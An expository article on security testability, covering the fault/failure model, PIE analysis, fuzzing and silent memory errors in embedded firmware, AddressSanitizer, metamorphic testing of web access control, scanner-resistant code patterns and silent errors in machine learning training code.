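# Security Testability and the Visibility of Failures in Machine Learning Systems

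## What testability is and how faults stay hidden

Security testability is how easy a computer system makes it for a tester to find its security faults. The tester has to create the conditions under which a fault matters and then notice that something has gone wrong. A system that makes either step hard can pass every test its developers run and still contain serious faults, because a test passes if it never reaches the faulty code or if nobody notices the bad result.

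Software engineers have studied testability for several decades, mostly in ordinary programs. The same ideas apply to machine learning systems, which learn their behaviour from examples instead of following written instructions. Failures in these systems are unusually hard to see because a harmful or manipulated answer can take the same form as a good one, without a crash or an error message.

A *fault* is a defect in code, data or a trained model that can lead to wrong behaviour. When a fault takes effect, it produces an *error state*, a wrong internal state that may not be visible from outside. A *failure* is behaviour that breaks a requirement. In security testing, the requirement is usually about who may read, change or do what. A *silent failure* is a failure or error state that gives no sign when it occurs.

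### Two senses of the word

IEEE 610.12, the standard glossary of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, defines testability for both systems and requirements. A system is testable to the extent that it helps people set test criteria and run tests to determine whether it meets them, and a requirement is testable to the extent that its wording permits such criteria. *Improving the Testability of Object-oriented Software during Testing and Debugging Processes* (Khatri, Chhillar and Singh, 2013) quotes the definition in full. For example, "The system shall protect patient records" doesn't specify anything a tester can check, whereas a tester can check "No account from outside the ward can open a patient's record" by logging in with an outside account and trying to open one.

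The other standard definition comes from ISO/IEC 25010, an international model of product quality. Its second edition, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), replaces the 2011 edition, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Systems and Software Engineering* (2024) adopts it without deviation. The model defines testability as the capability of a product to enable an "objective and feasible test" of whether it meets a requirement. Testability is listed under maintainability, along with properties such as modularity. Security is a separate characteristic, and its definition includes defence against attacks by malicious actors. The model has no entry that combines the two, so security testability amounts to applying the definition of testability to security requirements. Two other entries are also relevant: analysability, which covers diagnosing the causes of failures, and accountability,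 which means that people can trace an action to whoever or whatever performed it.

Both standards treat testability as ease of testing. *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research*, an early 1990s paper by Voas and Miller from a second research tradition, instead defines it as the probability that tests will reveal a program's faults if it has any. The same programs can rank in opposite order under the two definitions. For example, a program with no branches or loops might add up fifty amounts and report only whether the total is odd or even. It is very easy to test in the first sense because a single run executes every line, but if one of the amounts comes out wrong, the answer will still be right about half the time. A longer program with many branches that prints all fifty amounts takes more work to cover, but tests are much more likely to reveal a wrong amount.

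For security, the probability of revealing a fault is ultimately the more important sense of testability, though ease of testing affects how many tests people can run. Testability in either sense depends on more than the program. Khatri and colleagues call it extrinsic because it depends on the goals, methods and resources of the testing as well as on the software. Voas and Miller make this dependence exact by defining testability for a program together with a way of selecting inputs, so the same program may have high testability under one way of selecting inputs and low testability under another.

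Researchers did not always consider how the program itself affects testing. In *Testability of Software Components*, Freedman (1991) pointed out that work on test adequacy had tried to improve how tests were selected and had assumed that all programs were "easily testable".

### Controllability, observability and the oracle

*Controllability* is how easily a tester can set a system's inputs, state and configuration. *Observability* is how well a tester can tell what happened inside the system from what it exposes. Garousi, Felderer and Kılıçaslan (2018), in *A survey on software testability*, classified 208 papers and found these to be the two most frequently mentioned factors.

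Controllability and observability can fail separately. Khatri and colleagues, who take both ideas from the software-testing author Robert Binder, describe the symptoms. Without controllability, two tests that look identical give different results, and the tester cannot be sure what caused either. Without observability, a wrong result can look right because the error is in an output the tester cannot see.

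Security testing has many examples of poor controllability. Some faults matter only when something in a program's environment fails, such as when the operating system unexpectedly denies a request, and testers cannot easily cause such a failure. *Testing for Software Security*, a 2002 magazine article, notes that simulating even one usually means finding where the application uses the resource involved and then modifying the application's code.

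Observability covers a program's internal states, resource usage and other side effects as well as its outputs, according to the documentation of GNSS-SDR, an open-source receiver for satellite navigation signals. Security testing needs this broad definition because a program can return the correct answer and also write a password into a log file. A tester who checks only the answer would miss the leak.

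Once the output of a test run is visible, a person or program, called an *oracle*, still has to decide whether it is correct. A calculator's oracle might be a second calculator. For a request to open a document, the oracle needs information about who was entitled to open it, because the document looks the same whether or not it went to the right person. *Oracle coverage* is the probability that the oracle rejects a run whose observed output or state is wrong, so an oracle that catches three out of four such runs has a coverage of 0.75. This definition includes only observed outputs and states, so an oracle with perfect coverage still misses whatever the system does not expose.

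Software developers often neglect the oracle. Course notes from Harvey Mudd College ask students whether they would know correct behaviour if they saw it. According to the notes, some people design systems without clearly defining correct behaviour and expect to tune them until they seem satisfactory. The notes call this a poor plan for a designed system but add that it works for training neural networks, which include most of the systems in the later sections.

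### What security adds

A functional requirement specifies something that must happen, such as the correct password opening the account, and one run can demonstrate this for at least one case. A security requirement specifies something that must never happen, such as any other string opening the account. No practical number of runs can establish that it never will. O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Basic Observation*, from a book of recipes for testing applications, calls exhaustive security testing impossible both in theory and in practice.

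The second difficulty is the adversary. Irvine's *Security* describes computer security as enforcing policies in the presence of malicious users and malicious software. Ordinary reliability testing can draw inputs at random from the range that normal users produce, and a fault that almost no normal user would trigger hardly affects the result. An attacker, however, chooses inputs deliberately. Suppose a fault takes effect for exactly one of the 4.3 billion values that fit into 32 bits. At a thousand random tests a second, a tester would take about fifty days on average to find it, while an attacker who has read the code can send that value on the first try.

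The probabilistic sense of testability is limited in security, where an adversary chooses the inputs. Voas and Miller remark that a fault with zero probability of causing a failure is "not technically a fault at all", since nobody will ever observe a failure from it. That is reasonable when the probability refers to the inputs the system will receive. But an input that had probability zero in the tester's sample may be the only one an attacker sends.

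*Software Security Testing*, a 2004 article by Bruce Potter and Gary McGraw, adds a third difficulty, which is that security tests do not often produce an actual break-in and "thus present an observability problem". More often, the tester gets an unexpected outcome, such as an odd return value, that needs further expert analysis before anyone can say whether an attacker could use it. O'Reilly points out that the tester does have one advantage, because an attacker has to exploit a defect fully, while a tester only has to notice the warning sign and get the defect fixed.

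The article's main example shows that a product can pass ordinary tests and still fail hostile ones. Black Duck, then called Cigital, built two automated test suites for smart cards, the payment cards that run small programs. One suite checked that security functions such as the commands and cryptography worked. Most cards passed all of it. The other suite loaded hostile programs onto the card. These programs aborted transactions, left them uncommitted, filled the transaction buffers, and nested one transaction inside another, which the specification forbids. Every card failed this suite in some way. Some of the failures directly indicated critical vulnerabilities. For instance, bad handling of an interrupted transaction could let an attacker restore a card's stored balance after spending it. Other failures were less specific, and the testers had to investigate them further.

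The article doesn't give the number of cards or a breakdown of the failures, so it can't be used to estimate a failure rate. It does show that testing whether a security feature works is different from testing whether a system is secure. The card makers had tested the features diligently, but the faults were in how the cards behaved when somebody misused them.

### From fault to failure

A fault can exist without causing a failure. Voas and Miller describe three conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for a failure and must occur in sequence. This *fault/failure model* goes back to work in the 1980s by Morell and by Richardson and Thompson.

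1. *Execution*: an input causes the program to run the faulty code.
2. *Infection*: running that code leaves the program in an error state.
3. *Propagation*: the error state affects an output.

A server might store each visitor's name in a block of memory with room for 64 characters. The next position in memory holds a flag that marks the visitor as an administrator. The programmer meant to reject names longer than 64 characters but typed 65, and this wrong number is the fault.

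A request without a name never reaches the comparison, so the first condition fails. A request with a ten-character name reaches it, but both the wrong limit and the right limit would accept the name, so the program executes the fault while its internal state stays correct. Only a name of exactly 65 characters passes the check when it should not. Its last character then overwrites the flag, which creates an error state. If the server reloads the flag from its database before using it, the wrong value disappears, and Voas and Miller say that the program has cancelled the error. If the server uses the overwritten flag, the visitor becomes an administrator, and the third condition is met as soon as the server shows a page or accepts a command because of it.

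A tester could send all 65 characters and still miss the fault. If the test script requests only the welcome page, and that page is the same for everyone, the error state never reaches an output. If the script requests a page that only administrators should see but checks only that the server returned a page, the failure appears in the output but the oracle accepts it. Memory-error detectors help because they stop the program at the bad write, so the error state is visible without having to propagate.

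The model's third condition covers only effects that reach an output, but attackers also learn from effects that testers do not usually count as outputs. For example, the time a program takes to reject a password can depend on how much of the password was right, which leaks information even though every answer is correct.

### Estimating the links

Jeffrey Voas turned the three conditions into a measurement procedure called PIE, for propagation, infection and execution. It produces estimates for each *location* in a program, which is roughly a single instruction. Voas and Miller explain how PIE produces each estimate.

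To estimate execution, an analyst inserts a print command at the location, runs the program on inputs drawn at random from the expected distribution, and calculates the share of inputs that trigger the print. To estimate infection, the analyst makes a small change to the instruction, called a *mutant*, such as replacing a minus with a plus. The analyst then runs the program again and, each time the location executes, compares the resulting internal state with the state the original instruction would have produced. In Voas and Miller's example, ten runs execute the location 1,000 times and 345 of the states differ, which gives an estimate of 0.345. To estimate propagation, the analyst halts the program just after the location, puts a random value into one variable, lets the program continue, and checks whether the output changes. If it changes in 3 of 10 trials, the estimate is 0.3.

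Those two numbers are separate illustrations in the paper, but multiplying them shows how quickly a chain of moderate probabilities becomes a small one. Assume in addition that one input in ten reaches the location, and that it executes at most once per run:

P(failure) = P(execution) × P(infection, given execution) × P(propagation, given infection) = 0.10 × 0.345 × 0.3 ≈ 0.010

About one random test in 97 would reveal such a fault, and the tester needs about 288 tests for a 95% chance of at least one failure. These figures assume that somebody recognises every failure. Oracle coverage, the share of failures that are recognised, is a natural fourth factor in the product. With a coverage of 0.5, one test in 193 would reveal the fault, and the tester would need about twice as many tests.

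PIE does not need an oracle, because it compares a program with an altered copy of itself without checking whether either is correct. This makes it easy to automate, and Voas and Miller describe a tool, PISCES, that automated it for C programs. The running time grows with the square of the number of locations, so they recommend analyzing one module at a time. Two modules of 1,000 locations each take half as long to analyze separately as together. In preliminary experiments, the scores were highly correlated with faults at selected locations, which suggests a use in debugging. If a program fails very rarely, its developers can look first at the places where a fault would rarely show.

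The product above is a simplification. The figure of 0.345 is a proportion of executions, and in Voas and Miller's example the location executes about a hundred times per run, so the chance that at least one execution in a run goes wrong could be far higher. Ten trials is also a very small sample. The 95% confidence interval for 3 out of 10 is about 0.07 to 0.65, which would put the answer in the worked example anywhere between one test in 44 and one in 430. In practice the analyst gets a separate estimate from each of many mutants and many altered variables at each location.

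An independent attempt to reproduce Voas's results for one example supports the concern about the intermediate estimates. They were quite sensitive to minor variations in the procedure's parameters, although the final testability results agreed with his. One example is little evidence that the final scores are reliable in general, but it does suggest using them to compare places in a program and treating each intermediate estimate with caution.

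PIE is also limited for security because it alters only existing instructions, and many security faults are missing instructions. Potter and McGraw, for example, list missing access controls among the common design-level problems. If a check was never written, PIE has no location to mutate. Its random inputs are another problem. As explained earlier, a low score means that random tests will probably miss a fault at that location, but it doesn't measure how hard the fault would be for an attacker to reach.

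Voas and Miller hoped to use testability for more than debugging. They argued that if a program is unlikely to hide small faults, and many tests find no large ones, then it is unlikely to contain any faults. They called this a "squeeze play" but said they did not yet know whether industrial programs could be testable enough for it to work. Bertolino and Strigini later examined what one can infer from passed tests given a testability score.

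### Code that discards information

PIE needs a running program, but Voas and Miller also propose a rougher indicator, the *domain/range ratio*, that a designer can often work out from the specification. It is the number of possible inputs divided by the number of possible outputs. When the ratio is high, many different inputs lead to the same output, so a wrong internal value has a good chance of producing the right output by accident. Their example for a single instruction is *a* mod *b*, the remainder when *a* is divided by *b*. If *a* can be any whole number from 0 to 9,999 and *b* is 10, there are a thousand inputs for every output, and a randomly wrong *a* gives the correct remainder one time in ten.

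Security checks tend to have extreme ratios of possible inputs to possible outputs, because they reduce a complicated situation to "allow" or "deny". In a system with 1,000 users and 1,000 documents, where each user may open five documents, the access check has a million possible inputs and two possible outputs. Suppose a fault makes the check look up some other user's permissions every time. This is about as bad as an access-control fault can be. But the right answer to a random request is "deny" 99.5% of the time, and the other user's permissions also give "deny" 99.5% of the time. Only about one random test in a hundred gives a wrong result, and only half of those wrong results grant access that should be denied.

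The ratio is a crude guide. Unlike PIE, it ignores how often each input occurs, and the range of outputs is sometimes unknown until the program exists. Several instructions can also discard information together even though none of them does so alone. Voas and Miller claim only that the ratio roughly predicts testability, and that their experiments with PISCES were consistent with this.

Their advice to designers follows from it. Some modules have to discard information because their job is to distill data. Designers should gather this work into as few modules as possible and keep those modules small and simple, because random testing will do little for them and people will have to use path testing, proofs of correctness or, where the number of inputs allows it, exhaustive testing. Where they can, designers should also widen the range of outputs by having each module "reveal as much of its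 internal state as is practical". (The paper refers here to giving the implementation a higher ratio, but more outputs mean a lower one, and the argument only works with a lower ratio.) In the access check example, the module could return the name of the user whose permissions it consulted along with its decision. The fault would then be visible in every test, including the 99% in which "allow" or "deny" was correct.

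This advice conflicts with a principle that software engineers have taught since the 1970s, that a module should hide its internal workings so that other modules cannot depend on them. Voas and Miller accept the reasons for this principle, and agree that hiding makes software easier to move and reduces errors at interfaces. But they think designers have to weigh it against testability, especially in modules with a high ratio. Security makes this tradeoff harder than they allow, because an interface that shows internal state to testers may also show it to attackers.

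Government guidance has adopted the general idea but not the detail. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security controls that organisations use when they buy or build systems. Under control SA-17(6), as worded on the Aerospace Corporation's *SA-17(6)* page, organisations must require developers to structure security-relevant hardware, software and firmware "to facilitate testing". The control does not specify a ratio, interface or measurement. A developer could reasonably argue that a design complies if it isolates the access check in one small module that reports the reason for each decision.

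### Terms from machine learning

Everything so far assumes a program that someone wrote. In a machine learning system, the important part is a *model*, usually a neural network, whose behaviour nobody writes down. The network multiplies numbers representing an image or a text by other numbers called *weights*, adds up the results, passes them through simple functions, and repeats this over many layers. The numbers it computes along the way are its *activations*, which change with each input while the weights stay the same.

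The last layer often produces *output probabilities*. A model that classifies road signs might give 0.92 to "stop", 0.05 to "speed limit" and the rest to other signs, and the surrounding software then reports "stop". That step discards information in the way the domain/range ratio describes. If a change lowers 0.92 to 0.51, the software still reports "stop".

*Training* is the process that sets the weights. A training program runs the network on an example, measures the error in the output, and computes the *gradient* of that error, which is the direction in which a small change to the weights would increase the error most. It then moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction to reduce the error, and repeats this process a great many times. The program can also hold the weights fixed and compute a gradient with respect to the input. This gradient shows which small change to an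 image would most alter the model's score for "stop", which is useful both to attackers and to anyone testing the model against them.

A *language model* is a neural network trained on text to assign probabilities to the next piece of a text, usually a word or part of a word. To write an answer, a program picks a piece according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. The program usually picks with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs, which is the loss of controllability that Khatri and colleagues describe. An *agent* is a language model together with software that lets it act. When the model outputs a command to run code, open a web page or send a message, the software carries it out and gives the result back to the model as new text, repeating this until the task ends. An agent's final message may be accurate and polite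 even though the agent wrongly deleted a file ten steps earlier.

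## How ordinary software is made to reveal security faults

*Fuzzing* is one of the most common ways to look for security faults in ordinary programs. A fuzzer generates large numbers of malformed inputs, sends them to the program and monitors it for abnormal behaviour. The first fuzzers, in 1990, sent random data. Modern fuzzers usually alter valid inputs, build inputs from a description of the format, or choose the next input based on which parts of the code earlier inputs reached.

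A fuzzer usually relies on a crash to detect an error, because nobody has specified the right output for millions of malformed inputs. This works fairly well on desktop computers. The processor's memory management unit stops a program that touches memory outside its assigned regions. Compilers place a known value, called a stack canary, near the address a function will return to, and the program halts if that value has changed. The standard C library checks its records of allocated memory. Developers designed some of these mechanisms to stop attackers, but the mechanisms also turn hidden errors into crashes that a fuzzer can detect.

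### Memory errors without a crash

Small devices often lack these mechanisms. To measure the effect of this, Muench, Stijohann and colleagues (*What You Corrupt Is Not What You Crash*, 2018) inserted five kinds of memory fault into two widely used libraries: expat, which reads XML files, and mbed TLS, which encrypts connections. A stack-based buffer overflow writes past the end of a local variable, and a heap-based overflow writes past the end of a block of memory that the program requested while running. A double free releases the same block twice. A null pointer dereference uses memory address zero as if an object were stored there. A format string fault passes the sender's text to a printing function that interprets parts of it as commands. Each fault took effect only when the input had a specific length, which was different for each fault. For example, when an input was exactly 1,222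 bytes long, expat copied all of it into a 128-byte array.

The researchers compiled the faulty libraries for four platforms with ARM processors: a small computer running desktop Linux, a Linksys router running a reduced version of Linux, a Foscam IP camera whose processor has no memory management unit, and a development board with no operating system. Five faults in two libraries gave ten cases per platform.

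| Platform | Immediate crash or reboot | Late crash | Hang | Wrong results | No visible effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop Linux | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Router (embedded Linux) | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| IP camera | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Bare board | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The effect of the null pointer fault depends heavily on the platform. On the desktop system and the router, the memory management unit blocks the write and the program crashes. On the camera, address zero belongs to the kernel (the core of the operating system), so the write corrupts it. The camera hangs for a few seconds and then reboots, possibly because a hardware timer detects the hang. On the bare board, the write succeeds and the firmware (the device's built-in software) keeps running, but one library produces wrong results while the other shows no visible effect.

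Some visible outcomes are also hard to use. The router's late crashes often came only as the program exited. By then a fuzzer may have sent many more inputs, so the tester cannot easily tell which one caused the crash. Wrong results are even harder to use, because a fuzzer can recognise them only if it has the right answer for each input. It could send ordinary requests with known answers between the malformed ones, but this slows the test considerably.

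Muench and colleagues then tried to replace the missing mechanisms. They ran the firmware in an emulator, a program that imitates the device's processor, and added six checks on what the firmware did as it ran:

- *Segment tracking* compares every memory access with a map of valid regions, much as a memory management unit would.
- *Format specifier tracking* checks, at each call to a printing function, that the formatting commands come from a valid location.
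- *Heap object tracking* records the position and size of every block the firmware requests or releases.
- *Call stack tracking* checks that each function returns to the place that called it.
- *Call frame tracking* detects a continuous series of writes that runs from one function's area of the stack into another's.
- *Stack object tracking* compares each access with the size and position of the individual local variables.

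They tested these heuristics in a hundred one-hour fuzzing sessions against the bare-board version of expat, with the fuzzer set to trigger the inserted faults at fixed rates. On the physical board, the fuzzer had only a liveness check, which reported a crash when a reply was missing or differed from the expected one. It detected between 39% and 43% of the corrupting inputs, all of which triggered either the stack overflow or the format string fault. In the first experiment, the format string fault in expat had shown no effect on this board, perhaps because its effect depends on the exact text sent. In full emulation, the best single heuristic detected about 80% of the corrupting inputs. The combined heuristics detected every corruption in every session, even without call stack and call frame tracking, which stack object tracking made redundant.

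The monitoring also slowed testing less than one might expect. When one input in a hundred triggered a fault, the fully emulated firmware with the combined heuristics processed 19,387 inputs in an hour, compared with 12,681 on the physical board, because the emulator ran on much faster hardware. When one input in ten triggered a fault, the emulator processed 3,727 and the board 7,067, because each detected corruption forced a restart. Full emulation is rarely possible, however, because outside testers usually lack detailed documentation of the hardware. When the researchers instead forwarded the firmware's communication with its peripherals to the real device, the rate fell to about 166 inputs an hour. Some chips can record their own execution for a tester, although manufacturers sometimes disable this feature for security reasons.

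The perfect detection rate applies to five kinds of artificial fault in one library, and the researchers had chosen heuristics that could detect those kinds. They warn that error rates will vary with the target. The result is good evidence that the errors were detectable and that the board did not expose them. It is weaker evidence of how many unknown faults the same checks would find in a commercial product.

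A later paper, *µSBS*, by Salehi, Hughes and Crispo, shows that the problem also occurs with real faults. The researchers tested a known vulnerability in the firmware of a Broadcom Wi-Fi chip used in phones and routers. The firmware copies data from a wireless message into a 256-byte buffer, using a length that the message supplies, so an attacker can overflow the buffer and take control of the chip. When the researchers triggered the overflow, the firmware kept working with no visible side effect. They also examined 29 families of chips for embedded devices and found none with a memory management unit.

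Salehi and colleagues criticise the emulator approach because an analyst has to reverse-engineer each new firmware and annotate it by hand. Their tool disassembles the compiled firmware, inserts a check at every memory access and reassembles it, so it needs neither an emulator nor the source code. All 11 real firmware images they processed still worked correctly, and the tool detected the same classes of memory error as the earlier heuristics.

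### AddressSanitizer

When developers have the source code, they can use tools called sanitizers to have the compiler insert such checks. Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues developed the best-known one, AddressSanitizer, at Google for programs in languages such as C and C++, and described it in *AddressSanitizer* (2012). Like the other memory-error detectors mentioned earlier, it stops a program at the bad memory access itself.

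AddressSanitizer sets aside part of the program's memory as *shadow memory*, which records which other addresses in the program are valid. *Overview of AddressSanitizer* (2020) explains that the tool can find the shadow entry for any address by scaling the address and adding a fixed offset. One byte of shadow memory covers eight bytes of ordinary memory, so the scaling is a division by eight. Before each read or write, the inserted code looks up the shadow entry. If the entry marks the address as *poisoned*, or off limits, the program stops and prints an error report.

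The tool puts poisoned guard areas, called red zones, around each object, where faulty code is likely to write. In an example from slides published by the Linux Foundation (2013), the compiler puts 32 guard bytes before a 328-byte local array and 56 after it, poisons them when the function starts and clears the poison when it ends. For memory that a program requests while running, AddressSanitizer replaces the standard allocation function with one that adds red zones. When the program releases a block, the tool poisons it and quarantines it for a while, so that using the block during that time also stops the program.

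The server from the previous section stored names in a block of 64 characters and let a 65th character overwrite an administrator flag. If the name and the flag are separate objects, AddressSanitizer puts a red zone between them, and writing the 65th character there stops the program before the flag changes. AddressSanitizer's error report gives the line of code responsible and the place where the program allocated the memory. A test script that requested only the welcome page would now find the fault.

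Serebryany and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 73% with AddressSanitizer and reported more than 300 previously unknown bugs in the Chromium browser. The slowdown depends on the program. Early slides from LLVM (2011), the compiler project that includes the tool, show almost no slowdown for programs with a graphical interface, which rarely use the whole processor, and 1.5 to 4 times for server software. Memory use typically rose two to four times. LLVM's current documentation, *AddressSanitizer*, gives a typical slowdown of two times.

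AddressSanitizer misses some memory errors. It detects an overflow only if the bad access lands on poisoned memory. An index that is wrong by 10,000 can jump over the red zone into another valid object and go undetected. Course slides from the University of Michigan list this weakness and describe the tool as not secure against adversarial inputs. They also note that it does not detect reads of memory the program has never filled in, for which Google built a separate tool, MemorySanitizer. If the name and the flag are two fields of a single object, no red zone separates them, and the 65th character goes undetected. The quarantine has a fixed size, so the program eventually reuses released memory, and a late access to it may go undetected. Each check runs only when the code it guards runs, so someone still has to find an input that executes the fault.

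Checks inside a program are probably most useful when testers run the whole system. *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs with Real Faults* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2020) found that wrong internal states failed to reach the output 11.4% of the time in whole-system runs and 0% of the time in tests of single methods.

### Faults that never crash

Sanitizers don't detect when a server sends a private page to the wrong person, because every memory access is valid. An oracle for this failure needs a machine-readable list of who may see what, which large web systems often lack.

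*Metamorphic testing* avoids the need for that list by comparing runs with each other. A metamorphic relation is a relation that must hold between the outputs of two or more related inputs, even if nobody knows the right output for any of them. Bayati Chaleshtari, Pastore and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Testing for Web System Security*, illustrate this with a program *f* that finds the shortest path between points *a* and *b* in a network *G*. Checking that a path really is the shortest may be infeasible. But if the connections work in both directions, swapping the endpoints must not change the length:

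|f(G, a, b)| = |f(G, b, a)|

If the two lengths differ, the program is faulty. The first input is the *source input* and the altered one is the *follow-up input*. A faulty program can still satisfy a relation, for instance if it makes the same mistake in both directions, so matching outputs don't prove that either is right.

For web security, Bayati Chaleshtari and colleagues use relations in which the follow-up input imitates an attack. Their main example has two users, "tester" and "devel". A crawler, a program that explores a website by clicking through it, logs in as each of them and records the pages it can reach. Both users have links to a statistics page and a profile page, but only tester has a link to a page called startSlave. The test then proceeds as follows:

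1. It logs in as tester, requests startSlave and saves the page that comes back.
2. It repeats the same actions with devel's credentials, requesting the address of startSlave directly although devel has no link to it.
3. It compares the two pages. If devel received an error message or some other page, the relation holds. If both users received the same page, the test reports a vulnerability.

To reduce false alarms, the test skips any second user who supervises the first, since a supervisor may be entitled to see the page. It also skips pages that gave the first user an error, because it is unclear what the second user should see. It decides whether two pages are the same by measuring how many edits would turn one into the other.

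This relation replaces the missing access list with the assumption that users may open only the pages the interface leads them to. The assumption is reasonable for many systems, but a page that devel may legitimately open from a bookmark would cause a false alarm. If a developer has mistakenly put a link to startSlave in devel's menu, the test treats the page as permitted and misses the fault. The test could also miss a successful unauthorised request if the page contains so much personal content that the two versions look different.

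The researchers wrote 76 relations of this kind. One moves the system's clock forward about a year after a user logs in and checks that the next request no longer returns the usual page, since the system should ask for a new password. Another repeats a login over an unencrypted connection and checks that it fails. The researchers tried the relations on Jenkins, a server that automates software builds, and Joomla, a system for managing websites. The relations detected 85% of the targeted vulnerabilities, including a new one in Jenkins, and at most 0.19% of the follow-up inputs caused false alarms. The 85% excludes vulnerabilities outside the method's scope.

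Bayati Chaleshtari and colleagues also estimated how much of security testing has an oracle problem. The Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation, publishes a guide to testing the security of web applications. The researchers classified each of the 90 testing activities in the guide by what could decide its outcome.

| What decides the outcome | Activities |
|---|---|
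| Nothing, because the activity only gathers information | 19 |
| A crash or other obvious failure | 2 |
| A catalogue of known cases, such as default passwords | 6 |
| A tool for one kind of vulnerability | 22 |
| A metamorphic relation | 16 |
| A person | 25 |

Of the 90 activities, 71 need an oracle, and existing automation can supply one for 30 of them. The crashes and similar signs that fuzzing depends on serve only 2% of all 90. The metamorphic relations cover another 16, and the remaining 25 require human judgement. One of these is checking whether someone can evade the intended order of steps in a business process. In a pay-per-view television service, for example, only a person who understands the specification can decide whether a customer should be able to watch while their payment is pending.

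The count covers web applications and gives every activity the same weight. Crashes would help with a much larger share of the work in firmware written in C, where memory faults are a major danger. The count also relies on the judgement of researchers who were proposing a new method, though they published the details of their classification. Even if they misjudged several activities, a test programme that relied on crashes would still not cover most of the guide.

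### Designing a system for these tests

Testers can apply the relations only if the web system and the testing tools support them. Bayati Chaleshtari and colleagues turned these needs into testability guidelines. They examined 223 types of design weakness in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue, and found that their relations could test for 101. They identified ten features that these tests require. The most common, needed in 41 cases, is a testing tool that can change the values sent in a request. The next most common are a direct web address for the function under test (23 cases), the ability to log in with a prepared list of accounts (12) and control over the system's settings (8). They advise developers to provide these four first and note that most web systems and testing tools already have them. Less common needs include setting the system clock, which the password test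 above requires, and reading log files.

Grouped by type, 48% of the requirements concern controllability, 48% concern the testing tools and only 4% concern observability, although observability is the factor mentioned most often in the wider literature. The researchers explain that their method imitates a user, so it depends mainly on being able to perform a user's actions.

The 4% is probably also low because the researchers counted requirements only for weaknesses their method can detect, which are those whose effects appear in the system's responses. Of the 122 weaknesses it cannot detect, 60 require analysis of the program and 25 require a person to inspect the output. The method covers only one of the six audit weaknesses, which mostly concern what a system writes in its logs. The 4% therefore measures only the extra observability this method needs, and a tester looking for the other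 122 weaknesses might need much more.

### Code that scanners cannot follow

Program analysis often means *static analysis*, in which a scanner examines source code without running it. To look for code vulnerable to a database attack, for example, the scanner traces data from where a request enters the program to where the program builds a database command. If the data can get there without passing through a check, the scanner reports a possible vulnerability. The scanner needs no crash or test input, but it must be able to follow the code.

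Al Kassar, Clerici and colleagues (2022), in *Testability Tarpits*, studied code that makes this difficult. They experimented with commercial and open-source scanners and compiled more than 270 patterns in PHP and JavaScript that impede the analysis, which they call tarpits. Suppose a program assembles a function's name from pieces of text while it is running and then calls that function. The code is legitimate and may work perfectly, but a scanner may be unable to determine which function the program will call. If the scanner stops tracing the data there, it will miss any vulnerability further along.

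Tarpits turned out to be very common. According to SAP, the software company where several of the researchers worked, an average PHP application contains more than 21 of them, and even the best scanners cannot analyse more than 20 consecutive instructions before meeting one. (The two figures are compatible if the 21 are different patterns, each of which may occur many times.)

The researchers then replaced some of the patterns with equivalent code that scanners could analyse. In the example above, a developer could list the permitted functions and call each one by name. After such changes, existing scanners reported 440 new potential vulnerabilities in 48 projects. The researchers disclosed all of them to the developers, and 31 projects had confirmed findings by the time the study appeared. The changes were meant to preserve the programs' behaviour, so the vulnerabilities were presumably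 present when the same scanners examined the original code.

Al Kassar and colleagues suggest warning developers about tarpits while they are still writing the code. A later catalogue, OWASP's *sast testability patterns*, lists 105 patterns for JavaScript, 84 for PHP and 143 for Java. According to the catalogue, these patterns can cause false alarms as well as missed vulnerabilities. Rewriting code can also make a fault harder to find. *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert* (2026) examines this risk by testing CodeQL, a scanner that traces data as described above, on natural-looking rewrites of vulnerable code.

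## Why learned models fail silently

Machine learning systems contain plenty of ordinary code for training models and serving them to users. A fault in this code often doesn't crash anything. Training continues with a slightly wrong calculation and produces a model that works less well than it should. Developers rarely know exactly how well the model should have worked, so they may have no reason to suspect a fault.

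### Training code

Developers usually monitor training by watching the *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are and should fall as training proceeds. The loss falls unevenly even when everything works, so the effect of a small fault is hard to tell from noise. *TTrace* (2025) describes a faulty training program whose loss stayed close to the correct program's for many steps.

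*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) collects 88 silent training errors from bug reports, forums and industrial reports. The user's code caused 32% of them and the training framework another 32%. The rest came from mathematical operations (12%), hardware (12%), compilers (8%) and other sources (4%). The researchers selected errors with known causes, so the collection excludes undiagnosed ones.

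One of the errors affected BLOOM-176B, a language model with 176 billion weights. Hugging Face trained it in 2022 over three and a half months on 384 graphics processors (GPUs). The developers split most layers of the model across several GPUs, but kept a full copy of some small layers on each GPU, and these copies had to stay identical. The training software also used *gradient clipping*, which shrinks unusually large gradients so that no single step moves the weights too far. Because of a bug, it clipped the gradients of the copied layers on the first GPU only, so the copies received different updates and drifted apart.

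The loss and accuracy looked normal. The developers noticed the problem after ten days, while investigating another error. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small model, merging the mismatched copies raised the loss on test data by 2.7% after 2,000 steps and by 4.7% after 4,000.

Their tool, TrainCheck, detects such errors with *invariants*, which are rules that should hold throughout training. An example is "all copies of this layer have the same weights". Like a metamorphic relation, an invariant can reveal an error even if nobody knows the right values. Writing the rules by hand for every training program would take too long, so TrainCheck infers them from programs that people believe to be correct:

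1. It runs a few small example programs and records their function calls and the changes to the model.
2. It proposes candidate rules from a set of templates. One template requires two values to be equal, for example, and another requires certain functions to run in a certain order.
3. It checks each candidate against the records and notes where the rule held and where it failed.
4. It looks for a condition that separates the cases where the rule held from those where it failed. If it can't find one, it discards the rule.

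The search for a condition was essential for the BLOOM bug. In the example run, weights differed in 38 cases for every one in which they matched, because most layers were split. A method that kept only rules with few exceptions would have discarded the rule that weights should match. Using only two GPUs, TrainCheck found that this rule held whenever the software had marked a layer as not split.

The researchers then reproduced 20 real errors, 14 of which were not in their original collection. TrainCheck detected 18 of them, each within one training step of the fault taking effect. Detectors that monitored the loss and similar measures found only two, and in both cases the model had stopped learning entirely. The two errors TrainCheck missed involved values it doesn't record: a count of training steps and a variable inside the function that saves the model.

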